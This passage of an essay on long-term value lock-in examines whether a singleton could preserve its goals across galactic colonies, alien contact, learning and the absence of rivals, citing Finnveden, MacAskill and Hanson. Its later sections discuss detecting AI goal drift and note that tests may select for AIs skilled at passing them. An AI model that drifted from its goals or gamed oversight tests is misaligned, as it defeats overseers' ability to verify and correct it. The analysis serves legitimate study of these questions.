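Distance makes supervision harder. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution that only wanted to outlive the Earth could stay in a few neighbouring solar systems, where messages would take only a few years. If it settled the whole Milky Way, a question from the far side could take up to 100,000 years to arrive, and the answer would take just as long, so each colony would have to preserve the goal on its own. They think this is feasible with enough error correction, and that colonies could carry a fixed procedure for settling differences when they met.

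With enough colonies, a few failures are likely even so. If each of a billion colonies has a one in a million chance of losing the goal, about 1,000 will lose it. If those colonies keep to themselves, the institution has lost only a millionth of its territory. If some of them want to expand, the outcome depends on whether their neighbours can contain them.

If settlers can defend a star system indefinitely, as MacAskill thinks they might, their defences would protect a loyal colony from disloyal neighbours, but also a disloyal colony from the government. The disloyal colony would then be an independent rival, so a singleton could bring about its own end just by expanding.

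Millidge suggests that a ruler who expected a distant colony's goals to diverge might simply not send it. How far the ruler spread would then depend on how reliably it could build loyal successors. This policy is sensible if the ruler can stop everyone else from leaving, but any group that did leave could settle the territory the ruler left empty.

A single world power could not rule out competition from aliens. Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a power which dominated Earth's civilisation would still face competition in roughly a billion years from "grabby" aliens, meaning those that expand and take over the space around them. Finnveden and colleagues also think first contact is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions that favour the existence of aliens. Carlsmith suspects that life is so rare that there may be nobody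 within reach.

If aliens do arrive, a civilisation that has limited its own competitiveness may be at a disadvantage, and the size of that disadvantage depends on what it limited. Suppose two civilisations expand at the same speed for about a billion years before they meet, but one of them first spent a million years deciding what it wanted. The radius of its territory is 0.1% smaller than it could have been, and the volume is about 0.3% smaller, which is a very small loss for a million years of thought. A tax on outsourcers might not matter much either, if both civilisations had discovered every useful technology long ago. But a civilisation that never left home, or that gave up weapons research, could lose everything.

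A singleton that takes the threat of aliens seriously therefore faces a milder version of the pressure that Bostrom hoped it would end. It may have to give up some of what it values to prepare for rivals it never meets. But with a billion years to prepare, it can probably build defences without giving up things like poetry. If territory in space is easier to defend than to attack, the singleton could also keep whatever it had already settled.

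### Learning without drifting

A power alone in the universe would still have to learn, and learning could change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues point out that error correction doesn't prevent this. It guarantees that a computer runs its program correctly, but a program that runs correctly can still arrive at a new goal. Most goals depend on concepts whose meanings can shift. For example, an institution that exists to protect democracy would have to decide what "democracy" means when citizens can copy themselves or merge.

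They suggest several signs that an AI has drifted rather than merely learned. The AI may want something that plainly contradicts the stored goal. A less informed copy may hear an accurate summary of the AI's reasoning and feel sure that the AI has broken a rule. Or copies that hear the same arguments in different orders may reach different conclusions.

These checks would catch a lot of drift, but they might also block moral progress. Suppose Aristotle had founded the institution and left a copy of himself as its judge. An AI might conclude that slavery was wrong after studying it for a century. If Aristotle's copy heard only a short summary of the AI's argument, he might treat the conclusion as corruption, even though the full argument would have convinced him.

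An institution can avoid this mistake by allowing its goal to change only in approved ways, such as by a vote or after a long period of reflection. It then needs to tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one, a problem that Christiano's plan for people to think while their AIs compete also faced. Careful reflection might also lead everyone to similar conclusions, wherever they started. In that case, as Finnveden and colleagues accept, only institutions that refused to investigate some philosophical questions could keep unusual goals.

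MacAskill adds that people may not want to leave such questions open. Once people can edit their own minds, a religious zealot might choose to become certain of their faith, or a party member might prove their loyalty by making it permanent. Parents and governments could also design the next generation to agree with them. He worries that this would end one source of moral progress, the arrival of new people who don't share their elders' convictions.

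An institution whose top priority was preventing value drift could block troublesome arguments, then halt philosophy, and finally halt all technological and social change. Finnveden and colleagues think a society willing to do this could quite easily keep its values for millions of years. But it might never learn how to leave the Earth, which will probably become uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years. Most goals would also suffer long before then. For example, a book-lover who banned new ideas could protect existing libraries but would have hardly any new books to add to them.

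### Decay without rivals

MacAskill expects a world government to outlast other governments because no competitor would press it to change. Hanson sees that lack of pressure as a reason to expect decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he observes that some systems deteriorate while others keep renewing themselves. Large software systems become more tangled with each change, until their owners throw them away and start again. Legal codes grow more complicated, older firms grow more slowly, and empires fall. But biospheres and industries with many competing firms keep innovating. Hanson doesn't claim to know which group a world government would belong to.

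Hanson also argues against the idea that immortal AIs would have stable values. He notes that firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software has no fixed lifespan either, and it still changes and degrades.

The examples are suggestive, but they don't all show the same thing. Software becomes tangled largely because people keep altering it to suit new hardware and new customers. An exact copy of an old program works as well as it ever did on the same kind of machine. Some firms and empires may have fallen because newcomers overtook them, and might have lasted much longer without competitors. Still, a world power that wants to learn can't avoid altering itself. If it decayed until it broke apart, the pieces would compete with each other again.

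The government might also survive the decay, like the stagnant tyranny that Caplan fears. But Hanson adds in another post on Overcoming Bias that a world government might promise more than it could deliver.

He has since begun to worry about a world government that works well. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a world run by futarchy, a system he invented in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. This government's goal is to last as long as possible while keeping its residents happy. It might be very good at preventing the rise of rivals while its culture drifted and its population shrank comfortably towards extinction. The official goal would never change, but the founders would lose whatever they had forgotten to write into it, which might be most of what they cared about.

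Millidge gives a more general reason to fear life without competition. He argues that kindness and fairness evolved because groups that cooperated beat groups that didn't. When organisms have slack, meaning they can survive without doing their best, their traits drift at random, and most random changes are for the worse. If he is right, a singleton that merely ended competition might slowly lose the values it was protecting.

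Rivals force an agent to correct its mistakes, but only those that make it weaker. A region that neglects its roads may have to repair them when a neighbour starts to overtake it, but no neighbour will force it to bring back its poets. The same pressure that leads an agent to fix bad management also pushes it to give up goals that take many resources. Without rivals, a world power would lose a useful test of its competence, but it could replace that test with others. It could try new policies in a few provinces, let firms compete under rules it sets, pay people to look for its weaknesses, and ask stored copies of its founders whether they like the results.

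The tests would have to catch almost every serious fault. Suppose a serious fault appears in one decade out of a hundred, and any fault the tests miss becomes permanent. Without tests, the power has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 years without a permanent fault. Tests that catch 95% of faults raise that chance to 95%, but the chance of getting through 100,000 years is still less than 1%. For a 90% chance of getting through a million years, the tests could miss only about one fault in 10,000. They could miss many more if the power can repair old faults, which is another reason to keep copies of the original goal.

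Testing is also a form of selection. If the power promotes the AIs and officials that pass, it may eventually consist of those that are best at passing, just as the market that charged for tokens filled up with silent calculators. It could change its tests often and keep some secret. But a ruler who disliked the results could stop the tests, with no competitor to take advantage of the mistake. The power could protect its critics by giving some provinces the right to run their own tests and publish the results. If it also gave them enough strength to make the ruler listen, they would start to become its rivals.
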